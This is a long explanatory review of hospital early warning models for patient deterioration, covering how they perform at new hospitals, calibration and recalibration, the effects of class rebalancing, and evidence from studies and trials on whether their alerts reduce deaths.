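A model can pick up a hospital's testing habits from the way missing values are filled in. One common method uses the patient's last known value. Churpek and colleagues do this in eCARTv5, but they discard blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours because doctors tend to order those tests only for patients who are getting worse. Another method fills in a fixed number, so the model can detect whether staff ran the test and use that in its predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that a quarter of the externally tested ICU studies did not report how they handled missing data.

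Mismatched units and codes cause cruder errors. American laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while many European ones use micromoles per litre (µmol/L). A nearly normal result of 1.2 mg/dL is 106 µmol/L, and a model trained on the American unit would treat an unconverted 106 as severe kidney failure. This kind of mistake is easy to fix once found, but differences in definitions are harder to reconcile. Pike left out ventilation and the standard coma scale when moving models between databases, because the two sources recorded them in ways that could not be matched.

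Record-keeping practices also affect how soon a model can alert. According to its clearance summary, eCART uses a vital sign only after a nurse or another professional has confirmed it in the record. It will therefore alert later at a hospital where nurses confirm monitor readings in batches at the end of a round than at one where they confirm each reading at the bedside.

A hospital's treatment rules affect both a model's inputs and the label it predicts. The most extreme result in this literature is for the Criticality Index, which uses vital signs, laboratory results and drugs to predict whether a child will be in intensive care 6 to 30 hours later. It was developed from a database covering many US hospitals, and its AUROC was about 0.95 on children from the same database. Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, tested it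 at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which had supplied none of the data. The AUROC there was between 0.49 and 0.55, about the same as guessing.

The researchers point to local rules, such as those at Children's National, where any child under three who needs continuous asthma medication by inhaler or nebulizer goes to the ICU, as does any child who needs hourly neurological checks. Ventilated children there commonly receive antipsychotic drugs and nasal lubricants, which helps a locally trained model identify children in the ICU. These drugs would be less useful to the model at a hospital with different routines.

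Differences in admission rules would lower the AUROC, but they are unlikely to explain a fall to chance level. Hospitals disagree about borderline cases, but they generally keep children on ventilators in intensive care, and a model that recognized only those children would still do better than chance. A mismatch in how the two databases record drugs or measurements could produce such a result, though the study does not establish one. The cause matters to a hospital because a programmer could fix a data mismatch, while different admission rules would require a new model.

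### Fewer inputs

One remedy is to use only inputs that hospitals everywhere record similarly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with emergency patients in *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score*. They developed their models on 414,748 patients at one hospital in Seoul, using a transformer, a neural network that weighs different moments in a sequence against one another. One version used six vital signs, and the full version added seven laboratory results. They then ran both on patients in Boston, first unchanged and then after further training on a small share of the Boston data.

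| Event within 24 hours | Inputs | Seoul | Boston, unchanged | Boston, retrained on 1% | Boston, retrained on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU admission | Vital signs | 0.841 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.855 |
| ICU admission | Vital signs and laboratory | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| Breathing support | Vital signs | 0.895 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.870 |
| Breathing support | Vital signs and laboratory | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.875 | 0.897 |

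Including laboratory results improved the model's predictions slightly in Seoul but worsened them in Boston until the model had some local training. For septic shock, the unchanged full model did no better than MEWS (0.872 against 0.874), while the vital-signs version reached 0.905.

The developers divided each record into 15-minute steps and entered a zero for every missing value, which may explain much of this. Laboratory results come a few times a day at most, so most laboratory entries were zeros. The model could therefore learn from when Seoul doctors ordered blood tests, and Boston doctors order them at different times. Chang and colleagues mention differences in how often hospitals take measurements as one possible cause, along with overfitting and different patients.

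Even the best vital-signs version of a model uses less information than a full model that works properly. At Yale, eCARTv5, which has 97 inputs, outperformed NEWS at all seven hospitals. Simple inputs also don't guarantee consistent results. The Mayo model used only vital signs, age, sex and the timing of measurements, and its PPV ranged from 9% to 55%. NEWS uses a fixed formula that can't overfit to a hospital, yet its AUROC still varied by 0.09 between Yale's hospitals.

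### Training on many hospitals

Data from a single hospital can't separate that hospital's habits from the course of illness. When a model is trained on many hospitals, a habit that signals danger at one but means nothing at another gets less weight. To test this, Pike trained models on the multi-hospital collection instead of the Boston data. These models kept the benefit of measurement timing both in Boston and at other hospitals left out of training, even when the training sample was cut to 7,762 patients, the size of the original Boston group. Training on more Boston patients did not produce the same benefit. The variety of hospitals seems to matter more than the number of patients, although the two databases also differ in other ways.

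Developers can also use data from many hospitals to estimate how well a model will work at a new one. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* (2021) studied 74,944 COVID-19 patients at 260 British hospitals. The researchers trained the model on seven National Health Service regions, tested it on an eighth, and repeated this until each of the eight had been left out once. They then tested the final model on London, which had played no part in development. Testing by region gives a range of results, and a hospital manager can learn more from the worst region than from the average.

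Training on data from many hospitals doesn't guarantee that a model will work at a new one. The Criticality Index was trained that way and still failed in Washington, while M-CURES was trained at one hospital and held up at 12 others. M-CURES used nine inputs that analysts checked at each site, and its label was based mostly on treatment. The Criticality Index used 143 categories of drugs, and its label was based on the bed the child was in. Training on many hospitals can make a model less dependent on one hospital's habits, but it can't prepare the model for an admission rule that wasn't reflected in its training data.

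### Retraining on local patients

Training a model on the new hospital's patients is the most reliable way to recover lost accuracy. When Patel and colleagues rebuilt the Criticality Index from scratch on Children's National data, using the same inputs and methods, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.91 and 0.94. Vent.io, the San Diego ventilation model, also recovered much of its accuracy after it was retrained on Boston patients.

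The Korean model needed far less local data because its developers adjusted the existing model instead of building a new one. The 1% sample was about 1,600 patients, and at Boston's event rate about 110 of them would have had one of the events. The smallest hospital in the Yale comparison sent 512 ward patients to the ICU in under five years, so it would need about a year to collect 110 events. It would need more patients to test the adjusted model, because a model tested on the patients used to adjust it will look better than it is.

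Retraining also fits a model to the way a hospital records data now. When Pike retrained models on records with most measurements removed, the timing of measurements became useful again on sparse records, but the models did worse on complete ones. Recalibration, which corrects a model's predicted risks without changing the model itself, worked about as well as retraining when half the measurements were missing and less well when three-quarters were. Combining the predictions of the models with and without timing did better than recalibration alone, and the combination gave timing less weight as the records became sparser.

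When a model is trained to predict ICU care, part of the gain from retraining it at a new hospital comes from learning that hospital's admission rules. For example, a Criticality Index retrained at Children's National will give a two-year-old on continuous asthma medication a high score because of the hospital's admission rule for children under three. It may give an equally ill four-year-old a lower score.

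## Can the predicted risks be taken at face value?

A model can rank patients in the right order and still predict the wrong risk for all of them. In the general ward of 1,000 patients from the comparison with the cancer ward, the predicted risks of 1%, 10% and 40% were all correct. Suppose a second model predicts three times the correct odds of deteriorating for every patient, and the hospital's software alerts at a predicted risk of 20%.

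| Patients | Events | First model's risk | First model alerts? | Second model's risk | Second model alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7 | 1% | No | 3% | No |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | No | 25% | Yes |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | Yes | 67% | Yes |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.87, but the second alerts for 300 patients instead of 100, and its PPV is 20% instead of 40%. It detects 60 of the 67 events instead of 40, so a manager who looked only at sensitivity would prefer it. But the 200 extra alerts include nine false alarms for every true one, and a hospital that sets its threshold at 20% has decided to accept no more than four.

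### Three ways to measure calibration

*Average calibration* compares the number of events a model predicts with the number that happen. The second model predicts 137 events on this ward and there are 67. Statisticians usually express the gap as a calibration intercept, which uses the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The intercept is the constant that testers must add to every patient's logit to make the predicted and observed totals agree. Ideally it is 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*). The second model's intercept is −ln 3, or about −1.10.

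The *calibration slope* measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, and its ideal value is 1. If the slope is below 1, high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low, which often happens when a model has overfitted. If it is above 1, the predicted risks are too close to the average. On the cancer ward, the predicted and observed totals matched and the model's intercept was 0, but its slope was only about 0.55.

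A *calibration curve* plots the observed frequency of the event against the predicted risk, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The curve can show errors in one part of the range even when the intercept and slope look fine. On wards, it is least reliable at high predicted risks. Most patients have low scores, so the part of the curve where alerts go off may depend on very few people.

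### The recalibration formula

A hospital can often correct a model's risks without touching the model. Analysts take local patients whose outcomes they know and fit a logistic regression with two coefficients:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk and p′ is the corrected risk. The coefficient a raises or lowers all the risks, and b changes their spread, with values below 1 pulling extreme risks towards the middle. For the second model on the general ward, a = −1.10 and b = 1 correct a predicted risk of 25% to 10% and one of 67% to 40%.

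The cancer ward needs both coefficients. Fitting them gives a = −0.83 and b = 0.55. (This a differs from the calibration intercept, which testers calculate with b fixed at 1.)

| Original risk | Recalibrated risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 11% |
| 40% | 26% | 28% |

The corrected risks are much closer to the observed rates but not exact, because two coefficients can't correct every error in the calibration curve. The formula keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.60, and raising it would require changing the model itself.

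A model can have a high AUROC and still predict risks inaccurately. *Derivation and External Validation of a Risk Index* (2021) covers a model that predicts which patients will need dialysis or similar treatment after surgery. At external validation, its AUROC was 0.95, but its calibration slope was 1.28 and its intercept was 1.12. After recalibration, the slope was 1.00 and the intercept was 0.00. Fitting the slope and intercept and then testing them on the same patients always gives these perfect values, so a fair check needs patients who weren't used in the fit.

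### What a wrong risk costs

Net benefit, the measure that the Danish researchers used to compare XGB-EWS with NEWS, puts a figure on the damage. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm cancels 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 of a true alert. For the 1,000 patients on the general ward:

- The first model has 40 true alerts and 60 false ones, so its net benefit is 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 25.
- The second has 60 true and 240 false, which gives 60 − 0.25 × 240 = 0.
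- Alerting for everyone gives 67 − 0.25 × 933 = −166.
- Alerting for nobody gives 0.

At this threshold, the second model is no more useful than having no alerts, though it ranks patients exactly as well as the first. If the hospital alerted at 5% instead, both models would flag the same 300 patients and have the same net benefit. Miscalibration does harm only when it moves patients across the alert threshold, so testers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a decision curve.

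The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful. On a ward, the tenth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because staff start to ignore alarms.

### Rebalancing rare events

Some miscalibration arises during training. Deterioration is rare, so a model trained to predict it will seldom give anyone a risk above 50%. If its developers count only risks above 50% as positive, the model appears to miss almost everyone who deteriorates. In simulations by van den Goorbergh's group with an event rate of 1%, the median sensitivity at that cutoff was 0%.

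Many developers respond by rebalancing the training data until half the cases are positive. They can discard negative cases (undersampling), duplicate positive ones (oversampling), or create artificial positive cases that lie between similar real ones (SMOTE). The model then learns from data in which the event is far more common than on any ward.

For undersampling there is an exact correction, which comes from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*. If developers keep a fraction β of the negative cases, a model output of p corresponds to:

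true risk = βp ÷ (βp − p + 1)

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 predictions are positive, and the developers keep all of these and 1,000 of the 99,000 negatives. Then β = 1/99.

| Model's output | True risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

A nurse who reads 0.90 as a 90% risk overestimates the risk by a factor of 11. The formula multiplies the odds by β, so it is the recalibration formula with a = ln β and b = 1.

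That also predicts the size of the error, and the measured errors match it closely. Van den Goorbergh's group used logistic regression to simulate 24 combinations of sample size, event rate and number of inputs, 2,000 times each. The last row of the table is for a gradient-boosted model that predicts death within 48 hours in a German ICU. It comes from Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on ten clinical datasets in *Tipping the Balance*.

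| Data | Share with the event | Intercept expected after rebalancing (ln β) | Median or measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulated | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulated | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| ICU deaths, undersampled | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 |

Compared with no rebalancing, undersampling barely changed the ICU model's AUROC (0.88 versus 0.89) but raised its Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Predicting the average risk of 4.6% for every patient would have scored 0.044, so the undersampled model's probabilities were less accurate than using the average risk for everyone.

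Rebalancing generally does not improve how well a model ranks patients by risk. In the simulations, the median AUROC after rebalancing was never higher than without it. In the same paper's ovarian cancer example, rebalancing raised sensitivity from about 30% to about 70%, but so did lowering the threshold on the original model. At thresholds of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, meaning that referring nobody would have been better than using them. Across Andersen's ten datasets, rebalancing improved the AUROC in only one case, a model for low blood sugar in intensive care.

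Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to random forests, boosted trees and other methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. In every scenario, models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on rebalanced data. They then built models on records from the Boston ICU database to predict death within 90 days, and every model that used rebalancing overestimated the risk.

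It is less clear whether recalibration can undo the harm. Carriero's group corrected only the intercept, *a*, which repaired the average but left the slopes unchanged. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested corrections that can also change the spread of the risks, and reports that one of them removed the damage with almost no loss in ranking. The difference between the two results may therefore reflect the correction method more than a real disagreement.

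The same 2026 paper found that the β formula corrects predicted risks after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases change the relationship between the inputs and the event as well as the event rate. Andersen's ICU model is consistent with this. Its intercept was −0.91 after oversampling and −0.36 after SMOTE, so applying the full correction of −3.03 would have made the risks far too low.

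Ward models can also overstate risk. Jalali and colleagues trained their ICU-transfer models on all the admissions with a transfer and about a quarter of the rest. At that sampling rate, a raw output of 20% corresponds to a risk of about 6%. They describe the models as well calibrated because the transfer rate rose from the lowest fifth of scores to the highest. That rise shows that the models ranked patients well, but it could also appear if every predicted risk were four times too high.

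Training on the original data does not guarantee good risks either. Andersen's low-blood-sugar model had a slope of 0.11 before any rebalancing.

### When the score is not a probability

Some scores make no claim to be a risk. Nobody would read a NEWS2 of 6 or a Rothman Index of −20 as a percentage. The Epic Deterioration Index is easier to misread, because it runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a regression that produces probabilities. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, its risk estimates were consistently too high. The published sensitivities and PPVs allow a rough calculation of what each range of scores meant at those eight hospitals:

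| Epic index | Followed by an event within 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Below 37.4 | 0.4% |
| 37.4 to 63.9 | about 2% |
| 63.9 to 68.3 | about 5% |
| 68.3 or more | 10% |

The risk rises steeply with the score, so the index is informative, but a score of 70 does not mean a risk anywhere near 70%. Part of the gap exists because the test did not count rapid response calls, which Epic included in its training label. The researchers add that poor calibration may be expected from a model that combines several outcomes ranked by severity.

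A score's meaning also depends on the patients and on how predictions are counted. An alert threshold of 68.3 had a positive predictive value of 10% in the Midwest when every prediction was counted, while almost the same threshold had a value of 74% in the COVID-19 study.

A hospital can't change a vendor's formula, but it can convert the score into a local probability. It can run the score without showing it to staff, record the outcome it cares about over the time window in which staff would act, and make a table like the one above. With enough events, it can fit a logistic regression with the score as the only input to estimate the probability of that outcome at each score. It can then check whether the probabilities are accurate on medical and surgical wards separately, and for older and younger patients. It should display the probability under a different name from the vendor's score,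 because two numbers between 0 and 100 on the same screen would be easy to confuse.

### Calibration at new hospitals

The clearest evidence of good calibration in a deterioration model comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model* reports a calibration intercept of 0.00 and a slope of 0.96 in London, the region held out from training. This was a fairly easy test, because London's patients had the same disease and were treated in the same national health service as the training patients.

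DL-Poor, an existing model tested on the same Londoners, was also meant to predict deterioration during the stay. Its AUROC looks moderately lower than the new model's (0.67 against 0.77), but its predicted risks were much less accurate. The calibration intercept was 0.53, so the risks were too low on average, and the calibration slope was 0.13. Going by the predicted risks, a patient at 90% has 81 times the odds of deterioration of a patient at 10%, but with a slope of 0.13 the odds are less than twice as high.

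A model can be miscalibrated even at a hospital that resembles its training hospital. HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* describes a Dutch model, certified for use in the European Union, that predicts death or readmission after a patient leaves intensive care. Developers trained it in Amsterdam, but in Leiden, less than an hour away, its calibration was poor and its AUROC was 0.72. Retraining on local data raised the AUROC to 0.79.

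The Epic index overestimated risk and DL-Poor underestimated it, so a hospital can't correct whatever model it buys by lowering the predicted risks by a standard amount.

Published studies usually don't show whether a model's predicted risks are accurate. Few of the validations that Gerry's group reviewed in 2020 assessed calibration, and a recent review of a neighbouring field suggests that little has changed. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies published since 2021, of which two formally assessed calibration. One found good calibration at every site, and the other found that the model overestimated risk. A third study gave only a Brier score, which the reviewers did not count because it mixes calibration with ranking.

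Developers of rebalancing methods omit calibration just as often. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 empirical studies, and none reported a calibration measure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* collected AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, so hospitals can't use it to judge whether Epic's predicted risks are accurate either.

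### Calibration over the years

A model's predicted risks can also become inaccurate over time at the hospital where it was built. The standard demonstration is a 2017 study by Davis, Lasko and colleagues, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their AUROC but came to overestimate the risk. The error grew steadily for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. The error was closely linked to changes in how often kidney injury occurred.

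As with rebalancing, a model's predicted risks reflect the event rate in its training data. If the hospital's rate falls below that rate while the inputs look the same, every predicted risk is too high.

Newer work on related models has mostly measured how well they rank patients by risk. In Leiden, retraining on data up to 2015, 2017 or 2019 gave the same AUROC of 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019, so a few years' difference in the data did not affect ranking. The report doesn't give calibration figures for each round of retraining. Statlender's test of COVID-19 models on later patients also measured only ranking. Neither test would have detected the problem with Davis's seven models, which still ranked patients well after their predicted risks had become less accurate.

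Alerts can cause drift, because an alert that leads staff to prevent the event looks like a false alarm in the record. After a few years of successful alerts, the model will seem to overestimate risk, and analysts who recalibrate it on those records will lower the scores of the patients the alerts are helping. The Epic result in the Midwest does not have this problem because the index ran silently. A hospital with live alerts has to judge how much of any apparent overestimate comes from events the alerts helped prevent.

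### Is good ranking enough?

Some hospitals never use the predicted risk as a probability. A rapid response nurse who starts each shift by reviewing the ten highest-scoring patients needs only the ranking to be right, and tripling everyone's odds wouldn't change it. A hospital can also choose a threshold based on the results it produces. In the Epic validation, the researchers set one threshold to catch half the events and another to reach a PPV of 10%, and neither required the score to be a probability. On this view, developers should work on ranking patients correctly and leave calibration to people who quote risks to patients.

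That argument holds for a single ward whose patients and records have not changed since the hospital last checked. When they change, staff may not notice. Suppose the nurse on the general ward reviews the 100 highest scores, and 40 of those patients deteriorate. If better care then halves every patient's odds, she still reviews 100 patients, but only 25 deteriorate. When she instead reviews every patient above a fixed threshold, her workload can change too. If a change in record-keeping triples the odds that the model calculates, her 100 alerts become 300 and the PPV drops from 40% to 20%. The AUROC stays at 0.87 after either change, so a hospital that tracks only ranking will not detect the problem.

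A model can also rank patients correctly within each group but incorrectly across groups. Suppose it is accurate on one ward but predicts three times the true odds on another. A patient on the first ward with a true risk of 20% will have a predicted risk of 20%, while a patient on the second with a true risk of 10% will have a predicted risk of 25%, so a hospital-wide list will put the safer patient first.

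In the Epic validation, this seems to happen with age. Among patients whose highest score passed the alert threshold, those under 60 deteriorated 1.56 times as often as those aged 60 or over. Ranking patients by the index would therefore tend to put some older patients above younger ones who were more likely to deteriorate. Some of that difference may come from the label, since doctors send fewer very old patients to intensive care. In that case, the older patients may have been in as much danger as their scores implied.

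## Do alerts reduce deaths, and does that show the model is reliable?

In the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the Epic Deterioration Index ranked fifth of six scores by AUROC, behind NEWS. Yet after a group of New Jersey hospitals began using the same index for an alert programme, a smaller share of their sickest patients died. Either a mediocre model can save lives if staff respond well to its alerts, or deaths fell for reasons unrelated to the model.

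### The New Jersey programme

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals.

| | Before the programme | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

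In February 2023, a committee at RWJBarnabas's flagship hospital began preparing by checking how often alerts went off and whether they went off for the right patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The committee found the alerts oversensitive and adjusted them, set the top "red" tier at a score of 60, and sent red alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. According to Pennic (2026), *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the software doesn't send an alert if the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

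### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

The patients may have changed. The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24%, and about a quarter of that drop came from patient differences that the researchers could measure and correct for. Unrecorded differences could account for more of it.

The hospitals also changed other things. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* (2024) credits a sepsis alert alongside the deterioration index, and mentions a new process for learning from patient deaths. The health system was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system and expected to finish in October 2024. Deaths may have been falling anyway. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals where mortality was improving before they introduced a rapid response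 system.

Death rates in the high-risk group can also mislead because the group is defined by the score. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the programme, and 231 of them die. Training then leads nurses to record vital signs more fully, so another 200 milder cases also reach 60, of whom 10 die. The death rate in the high-risk group drops from 23.1% to 20.1%, although the programme has saved nobody. Risk adjustment removes this effect only to the extent that the adjusted variables show the extra patients were milder cases.

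The increase in rapid response calls also looks too small to explain the result. An 18% reduction in odds from the earlier death rate means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while 12.2 more stays per 100 had a call. If those extra calls were the whole cause, more than one in four would have had to prevent a death, in a group where fewer than one in four patients had been dying. Some of the benefit could have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway, or from doctors changing treatment without a call.

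The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior researcher, said it "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." The design does not support Pennic's claim that the study proved that earlier bedside visits reverse deterioration on the ward.

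### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

A stronger design compares hospitals that have the alerts with hospitals still waiting for them. The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. The model is a logistic regression that estimates each ward patient's risk of an unplanned ICU transfer or ward death within 12 hours. It updates the estimate every hour and alerts when the risk reaches 8%, a threshold that catches 49% of events.

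Ward staff never saw the scores. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed each flagged patient's record and phoned a rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. The doctor could start treatment, move the patient to the ICU, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or combine these.

Escobar and colleagues studied hospital stays in which the patient reached the threshold, comparing 15,487 at hospitals with the programme to 28,462 at hospitals without it. The second group included patients from the year before the first hospital started the programme. The researchers adjusted for illness, existing conditions and trends over time.

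| | Programme running | Not yet running | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 |
| Admitted to the ICU | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 |

The estimated reduction is 3.8 deaths per 100 flagged patients, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients flagged. Because deaths are counted for 30 days, a hospital can't improve its figures by discharging dying patients sooner, as it could if only in-hospital deaths were counted, as in New Jersey.

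Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, the risk of death barely changed (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). If care had been getting better everywhere, their deaths should have fallen too. But their ICU admissions fell by 6%, compared with 9% among flagged patients, so something other than alerts was probably reducing ICU use.

The evidence is weak on how the alerts would reduce deaths. Escobar's group looked for changes in how often staff took vital signs, which treatments they gave and whether they changed care directives, and found no clinically significant differences that could explain the fall in deaths. They could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. The rollout order was also mostly not random. The three hospitals with the most expected events went first, in random order, and the other 16 followed in an order based on geography and the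 availability of the setup teams.

### Toronto and Mount Sinai

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, a model developed on its own patients, on its general medicine ward. Verma and colleagues (2024) reported in *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* that deaths outside palliative care then fell from 2.1% of admissions to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74. On specialist wards without the system, they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. After the researchers accounted for that background change, the relative risk was 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24, so the data are consistent with anything from a halving of deaths to a 24% increase.

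Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* (2024) describes a trial with 2,740 patients on four wards in New York. Some wards received alerts from a machine-learning model, while on the others the software generated alerts but did not send them. Patients in the alert group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated, although the trial's formal title describes the alerts as a way "to prevent escalation of care". They were also more likely to receive drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. The hospital did not assign the alerts at random, so differences between wards could explain part of the result, and COVID-19 ended the trial early.

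### Stanford's patients near the threshold

Gallo and colleagues studied the Epic index at Stanford, where a score of 65 triggered an alert. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients just above and just below that threshold instead of comparing wards or periods. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first gets the alert and the meeting between nurse and physician that follows. A sudden drop in bad outcomes just above the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert.

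Of 9,938 patients admitted to four general medicine units in 2021 and 2022, 963 were close enough to the threshold to include. The alert was associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower risk of escalation (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). No measured patient characteristic changed abruptly at the threshold. This is good evidence that the alerts had an effect, but the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold of 65, and the confidence interval extends almost to zero.

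Escalation meant a rapid response call, an ICU transfer or a cardiac arrest, but not death. A bedside meeting can replace a rapid response call without helping the patient, so some of the drop in escalations may reflect who came to help. In New Jersey, rapid response calls rose by half after the alerts and the researchers counted this as part of the programme's success, whereas at Stanford fewer calls counted as success. Both programmes used the same index but sent its alerts to different people, so a change in rapid response calls does not show on its own whether patients benefited.

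### A randomized trial of nurses' concern

The strongest evidence that alerts reduce deaths comes from a trial of CONCERN, a model that uses nurses' record-keeping. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes, and the model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated hourly. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes how 74 hospital units in two US health systems were randomly assigned, half to show the icon and half to continue as usual. The trial ran for a year in each system between 2020 and 2022 and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The hospitals did not change their rules for responding to deterioration. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to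 Save Lives*).

| First event in the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned ICU transfer | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so at any moment a patient on a unit with the icon was about a third less likely to die than one on a usual-care unit. NEJM Clinician reports one death avoided for every 250 patients, based on the raw percentages. However, the usual-care group had more intensive care units (12 versus 9), where patients die more often. The adjusted ratio implies one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

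The table counts only the first event in each stay. A patient who died in the ICU after an unplanned transfer counts as a transfer, not a death, so extra transfers would reduce the recorded deaths even if they saved nobody. Based on the hazard ratios, the icon added about 100 transfers and reduced recorded deaths by about 100. The extra transfers would explain the whole drop only if all of those patients died, which is implausible. If a quarter of them died, they would explain a quarter of the drop.

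Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, and they switched from their planned unit-level analysis to a patient-level one. Such details can matter. The length-of-stay ratio for the icon group was 0.91 in the 2024 version, and the corrected figure is 0.96.

CONCERN depends on how nurses keep records, so the problem of measurement habits applies here too. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply where nursing practice differs, especially in other countries.

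### Trials that found no benefit

Other randomized trials have been less encouraging. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef et al., 2014) tested alerts for 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The software sent alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for the rest. ICU transfer rates were almost identical, at 17.8% when alerts were sent and 18.2% when they were hidden. Hospital deaths did not change, but patients whose alerts were sent had shorter stays.

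The trial was too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths. A trial would need about 1,600 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as Kaiser's, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

Pooling the trials has not solved this. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined six trials of three kinds of monitoring, with 13,716 observations on deaths. The table compares each kind with standard care, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the technology.

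| Technology | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from a predictive model | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Alerts from fixed rules or point scores | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

For ICU transfers, the odds ratio for predictive models was 0.95, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.52. The reviewers rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low. For deaths, the interval for predictive models includes both a larger benefit than Kaiser's and a doubling of the odds, so the analysis does not contradict the positive studies. The analysis leaves out CONCERN, by far the largest trial of a predictive model, which included both ward and ICU patients.

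Some trials were also hard to run without bias. In CoMET, only some beds had a risk display, and staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to those beds. That could make the display look harmful even if it helped.

### Alarm load and intensive care beds

Alerts take up staff time. Escobar's group describe a study by Bedoya and colleagues (2019) in which an automated version of NEWS changed neither ICU admissions nor deaths. The alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored them. Kaiser limited the burden by setting a threshold that produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and by having the remote nurses screen them all. It also kept rapid response nurses with no other patients on duty around the clock. Escobar's group note that Kaiser could afford this because 21 hospitals shared the remote centre, and that many hospitals could not do the same.

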